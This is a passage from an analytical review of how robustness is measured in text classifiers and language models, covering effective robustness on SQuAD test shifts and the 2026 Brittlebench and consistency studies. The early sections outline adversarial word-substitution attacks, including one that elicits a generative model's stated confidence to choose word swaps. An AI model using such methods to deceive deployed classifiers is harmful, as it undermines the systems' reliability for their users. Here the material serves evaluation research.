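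The zeros for the other two models may have the same cause. BERT, Flan-T5 and RoBERTa all seem to have got exactly 7 of 20 texts right in the shorter tests, and the average text length was nearly the same in each test. This would happen if the three tests used the same 20 texts, 7 of them had one label, and each model gave that label every time. No attack can succeed against a model that gives the same label whatever the input, but BERT could still have been easy to flip if its confidence was always close to 50%.

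This is only a guess, and it conflicts with the paper's description of RoBERTa as answering questions from SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test. But the inputs averaged under nine words, too short for both a question and its passage.

Gidatkar and colleagues also treat the 240 queries per attack on RoBERTa as the computation its robustness requires. But the attacker makes these queries, and a failed attack typically uses more of them because it tries every candidate on its list without finding one that works. The defended model doesn't need any more computing power to classify each text.

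Other results make real immunity unlikely. Raina and colleagues trained RoBERTa on film reviews to a clean accuracy of 88.3%. BAE, which like BERTAttack uses BERT to suggest replacements, cut this to 32.5%, and TextFooler cut it to 17.0%.

A list of each model's predicted labels would show whether RoBERTa and Flan-T5 gave the same answer every time. If they didn't, the next step would be to train all three models to normal accuracy on the task and run both attacks on each, using the same several hundred texts. If the success rate were still close to zero, recalibration and a label-only attack would show whether the attacks had lost their signal. It would also be easy to try the texts that fooled BERT on the other two models.

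### Does this happen with generative models?

Raina and colleagues tested only encoder models, which return a probability for each class, and name larger generative models as an open question. Many commercial models return only text, so an attacker can't see or recalibrate the raw scores.

Formento and colleagues got around this by asking the model how confident it was. They prompt it for several guesses at the label, then have it rate each guess on a five-step scale from "Highest" to "Lowest", and combine the answers into a rough probability for each class. The attack replaces up to five words in a text, keeping the replacements that lower the probability of the current answer.

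They tested the attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using film reviews, news articles and yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning. They report that it succeeded more often and with fewer queries than SSPAttack, the best earlier attack that used only the predicted label.

This suggests that the success of an attack on generative models depends partly on how much information it gets, though it doesn't test whether overconfidence makes those models look robust. A low success rate for a label-only attack may therefore overstate a model's robustness. An attack guided by stated confidence would get almost no guidance from a model that rated every guess "Highest". Changing the temperature afterwards wouldn't help, because the ratings would contain no differences to recover. The evaluator would have to rely on transferred texts, other kinds of attack and larger budgets.

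## Question-answering models: robustness beyond what clean accuracy predicts

Checks such as recalibration can show whether an attack worked, but they don't help compare two models with different clean accuracies. If a training method has an adjustable setting, as TRADES does, researchers can first tune the models to the same clean accuracy. They can't do this with finished models, so some researchers instead fit a trend across many models. Accuracy on unfamiliar data usually rises with clean accuracy, and researchers check which models do better than this trend predicts.

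Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced this measure for image classifiers and called it effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy the trend predicts from clean accuracy

Shifted data are test items that differ systematically from those in the clean test. They can be altered copies of the clean items or new items from another source, such as product reviews instead of encyclopedia articles.

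### A worked example

Researchers usually fit the trend on a logit scale. The logit of an accuracy p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Suppose the trend is:

logit(shifted accuracy) = 0.9 × logit(clean accuracy) − 0.6

For a clean accuracy of 90%, the logit is ln 9 = 2.20. The formula gives 1.38, which converts back to an accuracy of 79.9%. Here are two invented models:

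| | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Raw gap | Predicted shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 90% | 83% | 7 points | 79.9% | 3.1 points |
| Model Q | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 65.6% | 4.4 points |

Q loses more points than P, but models with Q's clean accuracy normally lose more than 14. Q therefore has higher effective robustness. P still gets more of the shifted items right, so most users would prefer it.

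The logit scale accounts for accuracy being harder to improve near the top. Going from 50% to 60% is the same distance on this scale as going from 90% to 93.1%. The scale also keeps predicted scores between 0% and 100%, which a straight line through the raw accuracies might not. The trend above predicts a gap of about 16 points at 60% clean accuracy, 10 points at 90% and 3 points at 98%, so a very accurate model can have a small gap without being unusually robust.

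Guessing remains a problem on the logit scale. A model that guesses on a task with two balanced classes scores about 50% on both tests. The trend above would predict 35.4% on the shifted test, giving the guesser an effective robustness of 14.6 points. On a real two-class task the trend would have to level off near 50%, which a straight line on the logit scale can't do. Leaving out models close to chance is safest.

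### Clean scores and shifted scores on SQuAD

SQuAD is a reading-comprehension test in which the model finds the answer to a question in a passage from Wikipedia. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) followed SQuAD's original procedure to make four new test sets, one each from other Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. They ran more than 100 SQuAD models on them and scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answers.

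A straight line accounted for 99% of the variation in scores on the new Wikipedia set, 97% on the New York Times set, and about 90% on the other two. Using a probit scale, which is very similar to a logit scale, raised the Amazon figure from 89% to 94%.

Even a line through just two of their models predicts the other scores well. The line logit(Amazon) = 0.90 × logit(SQuAD) − 0.85 passes through BERT-Large and the older AllenNLP BiDAF, and gives these results:

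| | SQuAD | Amazon | Raw gap | Predicted for Amazon | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenNLP BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 | 56.2 | 0.0 |
| Jenga | 82.8 | 64.1 | 18.7 | 63.7 | 0.4 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 69.2 | 16.7 | 68.5 | 0.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 | 80.8 | 0.0 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 | 85.6 | 0.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | 13.4 | 86.0 | −4.3 |
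| Humans | 95.1 | 92.1 | 3.0 | 86.0 | 6.1 |

XLNet-123 and BiDAF both score almost exactly where the line predicts, even though XLNet-123 looks more than twice as robust by raw gap. The human scores come from the researchers, who answered about 1,000 questions from each set. They lost only 3 points on the Amazon reviews, so the models' much larger losses can't be due only to harder questions or bad answer keys.

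XLNet is the only model in the table well off the line. On the New York Times questions, it lost nearly 10 points in F1 but 40 points in exact match. Many of its answers must have overlapped with the correct ones without matching them exactly, so part of this loss may come from where its answers began and ended rather than from choosing the wrong part of the text.

### Awadalla and colleagues' 350 models

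*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) extended this approach to over 350 models, from 11 million to 175 billion parameters. SQuAD was again the clean test. The 15 shifted test sets were the four above and 11 others, which included questions about film plots, medical articles and science textbooks.

None of the 15 sets consists of altered versions of existing questions. Awadalla and colleagues deliberately left out typos, synonym swaps and attacks, so their results show how well models handle unfamiliar sources and kinds of question, and not how well they handle altered wording. (One of the sets, DROP, is adversarial in a different sense, because the people who wrote its questions had to find ones that a BiDAF model couldn't answer.)

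Some of the sets are probably harder than SQuAD even for people, which would make a raw drop in score difficult to interpret, as with AdvGLUE. Effective robustness is less affected because it compares each model's score with the trend across models, and harder questions lower that trend too.

The researchers fitted the trend to models that had trained on all of SQuAD's training questions, with an added layer that marks where the answer starts and ends. They then compared other ways of adapting a model to the task:

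| Way of adapting the model | Average position relative to the trend |
|---|---|
| Added layer, with training on 16 to 1,024 questions | Close to it |
| RXF and FreeLB, two training methods meant to improve robustness | Close to it |
| Training on 16 to 1,024 questions, with the model writing its answer in response to a prompt | Above it |
| In-context learning (one or four worked examples in the prompt, no training) | Well above it |
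| Zero-shot (no examples or training) | Well above it |

Updating only a small share of a model's parameters, rather than all of them, made no noticeable difference to robustness beyond what clean accuracy predicts. The type of architecture made no noticeable difference either, and size had little effect among fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models.

But a model above the trend didn't necessarily score higher on the shifted sets. The best fine-tuned model and the best in-context model scored about the same there, although the fine-tuned model was more than 10 points ahead on SQuAD. The in-context model was more robust in the sense that its score dropped less.

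Some datasets didn't follow the average pattern. On SearchQA, a set of questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, most zero-shot and in-context models had no advantage, and only the large models GPT-J and OPT-175B did better than the rest. The researchers cut each passage to 200 tokens for the in-context tests, which may have removed the answers from some long passages and made these models look less robust than they were. On DROP, which requires some arithmetic, fine-tuned models' scores rose quickly once their SQuAD scores passed about 70, so a single straight line didn't fit the results.

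In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) used 14 datasets across three tasks to test whether models that need less training data to reach a given clean accuracy are more robust. They found this link only for some tasks and some ways of changing a model.

### When the trend is unreliable

Measuring effective robustness requires enough comparable models to fit a trend. An easy way to get them is to train the same model on different fractions of the data. Taori and colleagues did this with ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, and found that varying the amount of data moved models along the trend without changing their effective robustness.

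The test sets also have to be large. With the trend from the worked example, an error of 1 point in P's clean accuracy changes its predicted accuracy by 1.6 points. If each test had 500 separate items, P's effective robustness of 3.1 points would have a margin of error of about 5.4 points. With 10,000 items in each, the margin would be about 1.2 points, not counting uncertainty in the trend.

The relationship between clean accuracy and robustness can vary with the type of data and the size of the model. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that clean accuracy strongly predicts shifted accuracy for many kinds of image data, but less well for some artificial corruptions and for microscope images of tissue. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared language models' accuracy with the share of their answers that stayed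 the same under paraphrase. The correlation was −0.51 for models with up to 15 billion parameters and 0.79 for larger ones. Consistency is a different measure from shifted accuracy, but these results suggest that fitting one line to small and large models together could be misleading.

Choosing test items because a particular model got them wrong can also bend the trend. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that the classifier ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each extra point of accuracy on ordinary photographs came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. AdvGLUE might produce a similar bend, because BERT and RoBERTa got most of its items wrong. A straight line fitted to older models would then predict scores that are too low for newer ones,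 making them look unusually robust.

### An advantage that disappears with more training

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) took image models pretrained on large datasets, trained them further on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, and measured their effective robustness after every pass through the training data. Effective robustness rose and then declined. By the end of training, it had vanished on ImageNetV2, a newer test set made in the same way as ImageNet's, but some remained on two other shifted test sets.

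Accuracy on both clean and shifted images was still rising as the advantage disappeared. The trend from the worked example shows how this can happen:

| | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partway through training | 70% | 60.0% | 54.1% | 5.9 points |
| End of training | 85% | 72.3% | 72.3% | 0.0 points |

The model improves by 12.3 points on shifted data but loses all of its effective robustness. Stopping training early to preserve that robustness would produce a worse model. Awadalla and colleagues found a similar decline in effective robustness when they trained GPT models on 1,024 SQuAD questions instead of 16.

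A model can also have positive effective robustness even though its training method lowered its accuracy on shifted data. Taori and colleagues found that adversarially trained image models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on frames from videos. But for models with the ResNet-50 architecture, accuracy on those frames averaged 8.5 points lower than without adversarial training. They therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy that a training method causes, and consider a method useful only if it improves both measures.

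### Which test counts as clean?

Effective robustness also depends on the choice of clean test. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared image models trained on ImageNet with others trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. They used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test for both groups. The YFCC models looked more robust when the clean test was ImageNet, but mostly less robust when it came from YFCC.

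Models usually do best on the kind of data they trained on, so testing a model on a different kind of clean data lowers its clean accuracy. This lowers its predicted score on shifted data, which makes its actual score look better by comparison.

Shi and colleagues' solution is to predict shifted accuracy from two clean tests at once:

logit(shifted) = w₁ × logit(clean test 1) + w₂ × logit(clean test 2) + b

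They estimate w₁, w₂ and b from models trained on either dataset or a mixture of both. In a comparison of 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or both, the average effective robustness of the ImageNet models on one shifted test fell from 3.9 to 0.6 points.

The same issue could affect the question-answering results. Only the fine-tuned models were trained on SQuAD questions, so some of the zero-shot models' advantage may come from using SQuAD as the clean test. A second clean test, from a source that neither group was trained on, would help to show how much.

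For a model trained on much of the web, it isn't clear which test should count as clean, because its training data may include Wikipedia, Reddit and Amazon reviews, and possibly the test questions too. If model Q had memorised enough clean answers to raise its clean accuracy from 80% to 85%, its predicted shifted accuracy would rise from 65.6% to 72.3%. With the same 70% on shifted data, its effective robustness would fall from 4.4 points to −2.3. Memorising answers to the shifted questions would raise its effective robustness.

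Researchers can reduce such differences by training all the models on the same task before testing them. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) explains that the results can then depend heavily on the choice of training data, and proposes a method that needs no training set. But any such training could change the robustness that researchers want to measure, since further training can remove effective robustness.

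Artificial languages avoid some of these problems, because researchers can control what the model has seen and how far each test is from it. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on the language the models had learned, but the two did about equally well on altered versions of it. Awadalla and colleagues' best models showed the same pattern. In both cases, the in-context models had a smaller gap between the clean and shifted tests only because they did worse on the clean one.

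### When the shift is an attack on each model

The comparisons above used the same shifted test for every model. An attack that searches separately for wordings that lower each model's accuracy produces a different test for each one, so a model can be above the trend because it is more robust or because the search worked less well on it.

The overconfident DeBERTa is an extreme case. Its accuracy under TextFooler rose by 36.5 points while its clean accuracy stayed the same, so its effective robustness would have risen by 36.5 points too, although the model was no more robust.

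Models that score 0% under attack are also a practical problem, because the logit of 0% is undefined. The trend applies only to the attack, rules and search budget that produced the scores it was fitted to, since a longer search would lower those scores.

Miller and colleagues' study of SQuAD models included a mild form of tailoring. For each question, the AddSent attack tries adding up to five different distracting sentences to the passage, one at a time, and uses the one on which the model scores worst. AddOneSent picks one of the same sentences at random. The line accounted for 73% of the variation in F1 scores under AddSent and 79% under AddOneSent, compared with 89% to 99% for the four unaltered test sets. Most of the extra scatter therefore appeared even without tailoring, so some models really were better than others at ignoring the added sentences. But choosing among five sentences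 is a far weaker search than TextFooler's, which can take hundreds of queries.

Effective robustness is easier to interpret when the models differ in only one respect. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) compared two ways of training RoBERTa, one that adds a new classification layer and one in which the model fills in a prompt. For each method, training on 0.05% to 10% of the data produced models with a range of clean accuracies. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the prompt-trained models were more accurate under attack than classification-layer models with the same clean accuracy. This agrees with Awadalla and colleagues' result for prompts and small training sets. An evaluator would still need to check that the attack works equally well on both kinds of model.

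### Recent studies of language models

Many recent studies still report raw drops in accuracy. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested language models on reworded questions and found a correlation of 0.84 between a model's size and its drop on MMLU. The paper suggests that larger models are less robust on this task, but smaller models tend to be less accurate, so their accuracy has less room to fall. Fitting accuracy on the reworded questions against clean accuracy would show whether the larger models lost more than their clean accuracy predicts.

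Other studies do adjust for clean performance. *How Perturbations Propagate* compares how much altered input raises language models' prediction error relative to a baseline, and finds no consistent ranking of model families by robustness. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) fits a different trend, relating output consistency to task performance.

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) uses the adjustment to check whether a model that does better than expected on one shifted test also does so on another. It fine-tunes language models, tests them repeatedly during training, removes the part of each shifted score that clean performance predicts, and correlates the remainders across test sets. Without the adjustment, scores on two shifted tests could correlate just because models with higher clean performance score higher on both.

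For image classifiers, Taori and colleagues found little connection of this kind. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated at 0.24 with robustness to artificial corruptions such as blur, and at −0.05 with robustness to attacks. If language models are similar, a model that resists TextFooler unusually well may have no advantage on questions about Amazon reviews.

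## Two studies from 2026: whether robustness is separate from accuracy

Measures such as effective robustness are useful only if models with the same accuracy can differ in robustness. Two studies from early 2026 disagree about how much such models differ. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues argue that a model becomes robust on a task once it has mastered that task, so researchers can pay less attention to measuring robustness. A month later, Romanou and colleagues concluded from Brittlebench that robustness is "a distinct axis of model behavior" that can't be inferred from average performance.

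### Nine models asked in 24 ways

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues took 100 items from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews (IMDB) and yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) to graduate-level science questions (GPQA). They ran nine open models on every item in 24 configurations, which gave about 130,000 answers. The configurations were all the combinations of:

- two wordings of the instructions
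- two or four worked examples
- normal text, text with its spaces replaced by another character such as a tab, or text with a random string at each end
- a sampling temperature of 0.2 or 0.6

None of these changes the words of the question itself, so the study doesn't cover typos or synonyms.

The main measure was output consistency, the share of items on which a model gave the same answer in all 24 configurations. On IMDB, accuracy ranged from 95% to 97% and consistency from 81% to 94%. Both were lower on harder datasets. Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, a linear fit on accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency, and each additional percentage point of accuracy was associated with about 1.05 more points of consistency.

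Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also compared these results with a random baseline, in which a model's answers to different versions of an item are independent. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each prompt would then get all 24 versions of an item right 0.97²⁴ = 48% of the time. Real models were far more consistent than this. The baseline is close to zero when accuracy is below about 80%, but models still gave consistent answers to many items on the harder datasets. They conclude that the link between accuracy and consistency is much stronger than high accuracy alone would produce.

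### How much of the link is built in

Some of the correlation is unavoidable. The right answer to an item is the same in every version, so a model that is always right is also always consistent. A model with 97% accuracy gives 72 wrong answers to the 2,400 prompts for one dataset. Even if each error fell on a different item, 28 of the 100 items would have none, so consistency can't be below 28%. At 99% accuracy the minimum is 76%. Below about 96% there is no minimum, so this explains the correlation only at accuracies above that.

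A more serious problem is that the random baseline assumes all items are equally difficult. Suppose a model has a 99.9% chance of being right on each version of 94 easy items and a 50% chance on each version of six hard ones. Its accuracy is about 97%. The baseline predicts 47% consistency, but the real figure would be 92%, because almost all the errors fall on the same six items. The 45-point gap comes entirely from differences in item difficulty.

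The 92.4% also comes mostly from differences between datasets. Based on the accuracies in the paper, about 87% of the variance in accuracy was between datasets and only 13% was between models on the same dataset. The line therefore mainly shows that models are more consistent on easy datasets than on hard ones. This supports the claim that consistency depends on the task, but it is weak evidence about whether the more accurate of two models will also be more consistent.

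Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in consistency. On BoolQ, the accuracies of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models differed by about one point, but the larger model (gpt-oss-120b) was consistent on 78% of items and the smaller one (gpt-oss-20b) on 56%. With 100 items, the margin of error on that 22-point difference is about 13 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On MMLU, the two models differed by 6 points in accuracy and 40 points in consistency.

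Ashury-Tahan and colleagues find further support in ToRR, an earlier benchmark of questions about tables, which measures robustness by how much a model's score on each item varies. Across 14 models, the correlation between performance and robustness is 0.98 on WikiTableQuestions, where most models scored above 80%, but about −0.1 on the harder FinQA.

Most of the difference comes from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which had an accuracy of 4% on FinQA and the highest robustness of all 14 models, at 63%. Its robustness was high because a model that is nearly always wrong has a very stable score. Without it, the correlation on FinQA rises to about 0.6. A correlation between accuracy and robustness among competent models may therefore not extend to weak ones.

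Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that models are already reliable enough to deploy on older, easier tasks. But even on IMDB, each model gave more than one label to some reviews, from 6% to 19% of them depending on the model. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the input, since a model that samples its answers can give different answers to the same prompt. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so their results can't show how often this happened.

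### What Brittlebench changed

Romanou and colleagues altered the questions much more heavily. They applied 15 kinds of edit to six multiple-choice benchmarks and tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. Under the default settings, each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo. Another edit inserted one to ten spaces after about a tenth of the characters.

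Edits that changed the correct answer are unlikely to explain the drops. The model used to check the riskiest word-level edits flagged only five of 2,400 for removing crucial information, for example by splitting "greater than". All five came from just two benchmarks and two kinds of edit, so they make up at most 1.25% of the items affected.

The table gives accuracy on the unaltered questions, averaged over the six benchmarks, and the number of points that each edit took away. None of the prompts contained worked examples:

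| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered questions | 78.6% | 74.0% | 78.5% |
| Typos | 4.3 | 9.3 | 8.5 |
| Common words deleted | 4.6 | 8.3 | 5.9 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| Words merged | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Words split | 1.9 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.2 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| Quotation marks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 16.5 |

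Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-8B had almost exactly the same clean accuracy, so it can't explain the differences between them. Typos cost Qwen twice as many points as Claude, and quotation marks cost it almost nine times as many, while extra spaces cost Claude five times as many as Qwen. This supports the view that accuracy doesn't determine robustness. It also suggests that robustness isn't a single quality, since each model was more robust to some edits and less robust to others. (The comparison isn't perfect, because the two models may have answered in different formats.)

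GPT-5 lost at least 3.5 points under each of the 12 edits other than padding, but hardly any when the prompt was padded with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks. Even spaces around punctuation, which lowered Claude's score by only 0.2 points, had this effect on GPT-5. This may be because something else differed between the two groups of runs. If that difference accounts for about 3.5 points of each of the 12 drops, typos themselves lowered GPT-5's score by about 6 points rather than 9.3. A second run on the unaltered questions would help settle this.

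Romanou and colleagues summarise each group of edits by its largest drop. The largest of several measurements tends to be too high, because it is likely to be one that chance has pushed up. If six edits each truly lowered the score by 3 points, and each measured drop had a standard error of 1 point, the largest measured drop would average about 4.3 points. Averaging the drops over all six word-level edits avoids this bias. The average drop was 3.2 points for Claude and 5.5 for GPT-5, compared with largest drops of 6.5 and 9.3.

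The benchmarks also differed a lot. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% confidence intervals for the largest word-level drop ran from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. These results are not strong evidence that GPT-5 is less robust than Claude in general.

Some of the drops among the open models probably come from answers that the grading program couldn't read. With worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.1% on unaltered questions and 10.7% with quotation marks around the prompt. Guessing would score higher than 10.7% on these benchmarks, so the model must often have failed to give an answer in the required form.

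Word-level edits were most damaging when a model had to write code. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models often copied the broken spacing into their programs, writing "numbe r" for "number", and the programs then failed to run. The lower scores are useful to a developer who expects messy prompts, but they give very little evidence about whether the models could still work out a solution.

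### Dividing the variance between items and wordings

Romanou and colleagues also wanted to know how much of a model's success depends on which question it gets and how much on how the question is written. They score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and split the variance of these scores into two parts:

total variance = variance between items + average variance within items

The first part comes from some items being harder than others, and the second comes from the model getting the same item right in some versions and wrong in others. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total.

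Suppose a model answers four versions of each of four items:

| Item | Versions answered correctly | Share correct | Variance within the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 of 4 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.2500 |
| 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |

If a model gets a share *p* of an item's versions right, the variance within that item is *p*(1 − *p*). The last column averages 0.109. The variance between items is the variance of the four shares, which is 0.137. The total is 0.246, so the brittleness score is 0.109 ÷ 0.246 = 0.44.

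In Brittlebench, the score was about half for most of the open models and above a quarter for the commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues take this as evidence that robustness is distinct from average performance. But the score itself depends on accuracy. Consider two models that are equally unstable, each changing between right and wrong on only 2% of items:

| | Right in every version | Wrong in every version | Right in half the versions | Accuracy | Brittleness score |
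|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 0% | 2% | 99% | 0.51 |
| Model B | 49% | 49% | 2% | 50% | 0.02 |

The variance within items is 0.005 for both models. The total variance equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is 0.0099 for A and 0.25 for B. A's score is 25 times higher only because A gets so few items wrong that its variance between items is small. A brittleness score of one half therefore doesn't mean that wording affects half of a model's answers.

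Guessing also produces high scores. If a model guesses afresh in every version, no item is harder for it than any other, so nearly all its variance is within items and its score is close to 1. Over half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA was within items, which Romanou and colleagues attribute to models having reached similar levels of competence on these benchmarks. For GPQA, guessing seems at least as likely an explanation, since it was the hardest of the six datasets that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used, with an average accuracy of 45%.

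The score works better for comparing two models with the same accuracy on the same items. Their total variance is equal, so the model with the higher score changes between right and wrong more often.

Chance variation between runs can also raise the score. If a model has an 80% chance of getting an item right however the item is written, its answers will differ between versions, and the calculation will count this as an effect of wording. Romanou and colleagues give a longer formula with a third part for variation between repeated runs of the same prompt. They couldn't estimate that part because they ran each version only once, so they describe the share attributed to wording as an upper limit. This affects the commercial models most, because the scoring method they describe for the open models uses the probabilities of the answer options and should give the same result every time.

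### Changes in model rankings

Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open models on each benchmark before and after every edit, and the order changed in 63% of cases. Such changes may matter even to a developer who wouldn't mind an edit lowering every model's accuracy as long as the best model stayed the best.

The 63% includes any change in ranking, even a swap between two models with nearly equal scores. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, for example, were less than 2 points apart on average. On a benchmark with a few hundred questions, differences this small can reverse by chance. The 63% would therefore be easier to interpret alongside a figure for how often rankings change between two samples of unaltered questions.

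The rank correlations are more informative because they reflect how far models move in the ranking. With six models, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94, and moving one model by three places lowers it to 0.66. In prompts without worked examples, the average correlation was 0.91 for added spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typos, 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for extra line breaks. So most edits to the words left the order mostly unchanged, but some kinds of padding changed it considerably.

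### Step-by-step reasoning

A model that reasons before it answers might be able to work out what a garbled question means. Romanou and colleagues tested this by asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step about questions with typos, deleted words or extra spaces:

| | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, altered | Drop | Increase in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points | 35% |
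| With reasoning | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points | 34% |

Reasoning made the drop 0.41 points smaller. The difference was statistically significant, but Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that it is small in practice.

Higher clean accuracy can explain most of the improvement. The edits raised the error rate by about a third in both conditions, and Claude made fewer errors to begin with when it reasoned. On the logit scale used for effective robustness, the same shift that lowered accuracy without reasoning from 92.00% to 89.21% would lower accuracy with reasoning from 93.02% to 90.55%, a drop of 2.47 points. This accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement and leaves less than 0.1 points for better resistance to the edits. Reasoning therefore made Claude more accurate on both the original and edited questions, but hardly more robust.

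### How far the two conclusions conflict

The two studies use measures that can move in opposite directions. Suppose one model takes an easy test and a hard one:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Right in every version | 94% | 50% |
| Wrong in every version, with the same answer | 0% | 30% |
| Right in half the versions | 6% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 97% | 60% |
| Output consistency | 94% | 80% |
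| Brittleness score | 0.52 | 0.21 |

The model is more robust on the easy test when measured by output consistency, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues would predict, but its brittleness score is more than twice as high there. Both measures are correct, because fewer answers change on the easy test but those changes make up a larger share of a smaller total variance.

The studies also compare different things. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues find that a model is usually more consistent on tasks where it is more accurate. Romanou and colleagues look at how a single model's results vary between versions of the same question. Accuracy could therefore predict consistency across tasks even if wording changes many answers within one task.

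The studies also used different models and edits. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested no closed models, and they warn that their conclusions may not hold for strong attacks. Changing the instructions or adding a random string is much milder than putting typos in half the words of a question, so a model could easily handle the first kind of edit and fail on the second.

The real disagreement is over whether researchers still need to measure robustness separately. The evidence favours Romanou and colleagues' position, although their brittleness score is not the best support for it. The gpt-oss models had nearly equal accuracy on BoolQ but very different consistency, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-8B had equal accuracy but different weaknesses. Accuracy gives a reasonable first estimate of a model's robustness, especially across tasks of very different difficulty, but choosing between two good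 models still requires testing robustness directly.

Other studies are also divided. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analysed 132,000 prompt variations and found that prompts with higher average performance were more stable when their style changed. This agrees with Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, though the study compared prompts rather than models. Ganesh and colleagues, by contrast, compared two Qwen models and concluded that clean accuracy doesn't predict robustness to typos.

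*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tested AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. It reports that reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, but that their reliability had improved less than their accuracy. Larger models were generally more robust, but often less consistent between repeated runs. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues varied the prompt and the sampling temperature together, so they would have counted both sensitivity to the prompt and variation between runs as inconsistency.

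### Several kinds of error at once

Users often make more than one kind of mistake in a message. Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of edits to MMLU questions, and some pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45%, much more than single edits did. The order of the two edits also affected the result.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, tested a common combination. They used a program to rewrite prompts as a beginner in English might write them, with versions for speakers of eight other languages, and then added typos at three rates. They measured how the two problems combine with an interaction term:

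interaction = drop from non-native English + drop from typos − drop from both together

Zero means that the two drops simply add up. A positive number means that the combination does less damage than the sum. These are the MMLU results for two of their four models at the highest typo rate, averaged over the eight languages:

| | Unaltered | Typos | Non-native English | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
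| ChatGPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 80.8% | 70.4% | 66.0% | 0.5 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.2% | 50.1% | 48.6% | 42.2% | 12.8 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the combined effect on MMLU is smaller than the sum of the separate effects for all four models. They report an interaction of about 11 points for ChatGPT-5.2, but the interaction calculated from their accuracies is close to zero at every typo rate.

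Llama's large interaction may come from an error in its listed accuracy on unaltered questions. At the lowest typo rate, typos in standard English lowered Llama's accuracy by 10.5 points and the other models' by 0.6 to 2.0. The same rate of typos in non-native English lowered Llama's accuracy by only about 1 point. Llama's listed accuracy on unaltered questions is also exactly the same as Qwen2.5-7B's. If the true figure were about 60%, Llama's interaction would be less than 4 points, and the effects of the two kinds of error would be roughly additive for every model. On GSM8K, the average interaction was also close to zero.

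A 15-point drop for ChatGPT-5.2 from non-native English alone is surprisingly large. Liu and colleagues describe the rewritten prompts as equivalent in meaning, but a beginner's vocabulary may be too small to state a legal or medical question precisely. If the rewriting removed information needed to answer some questions, part of the drop would not reflect a lack of robustness.

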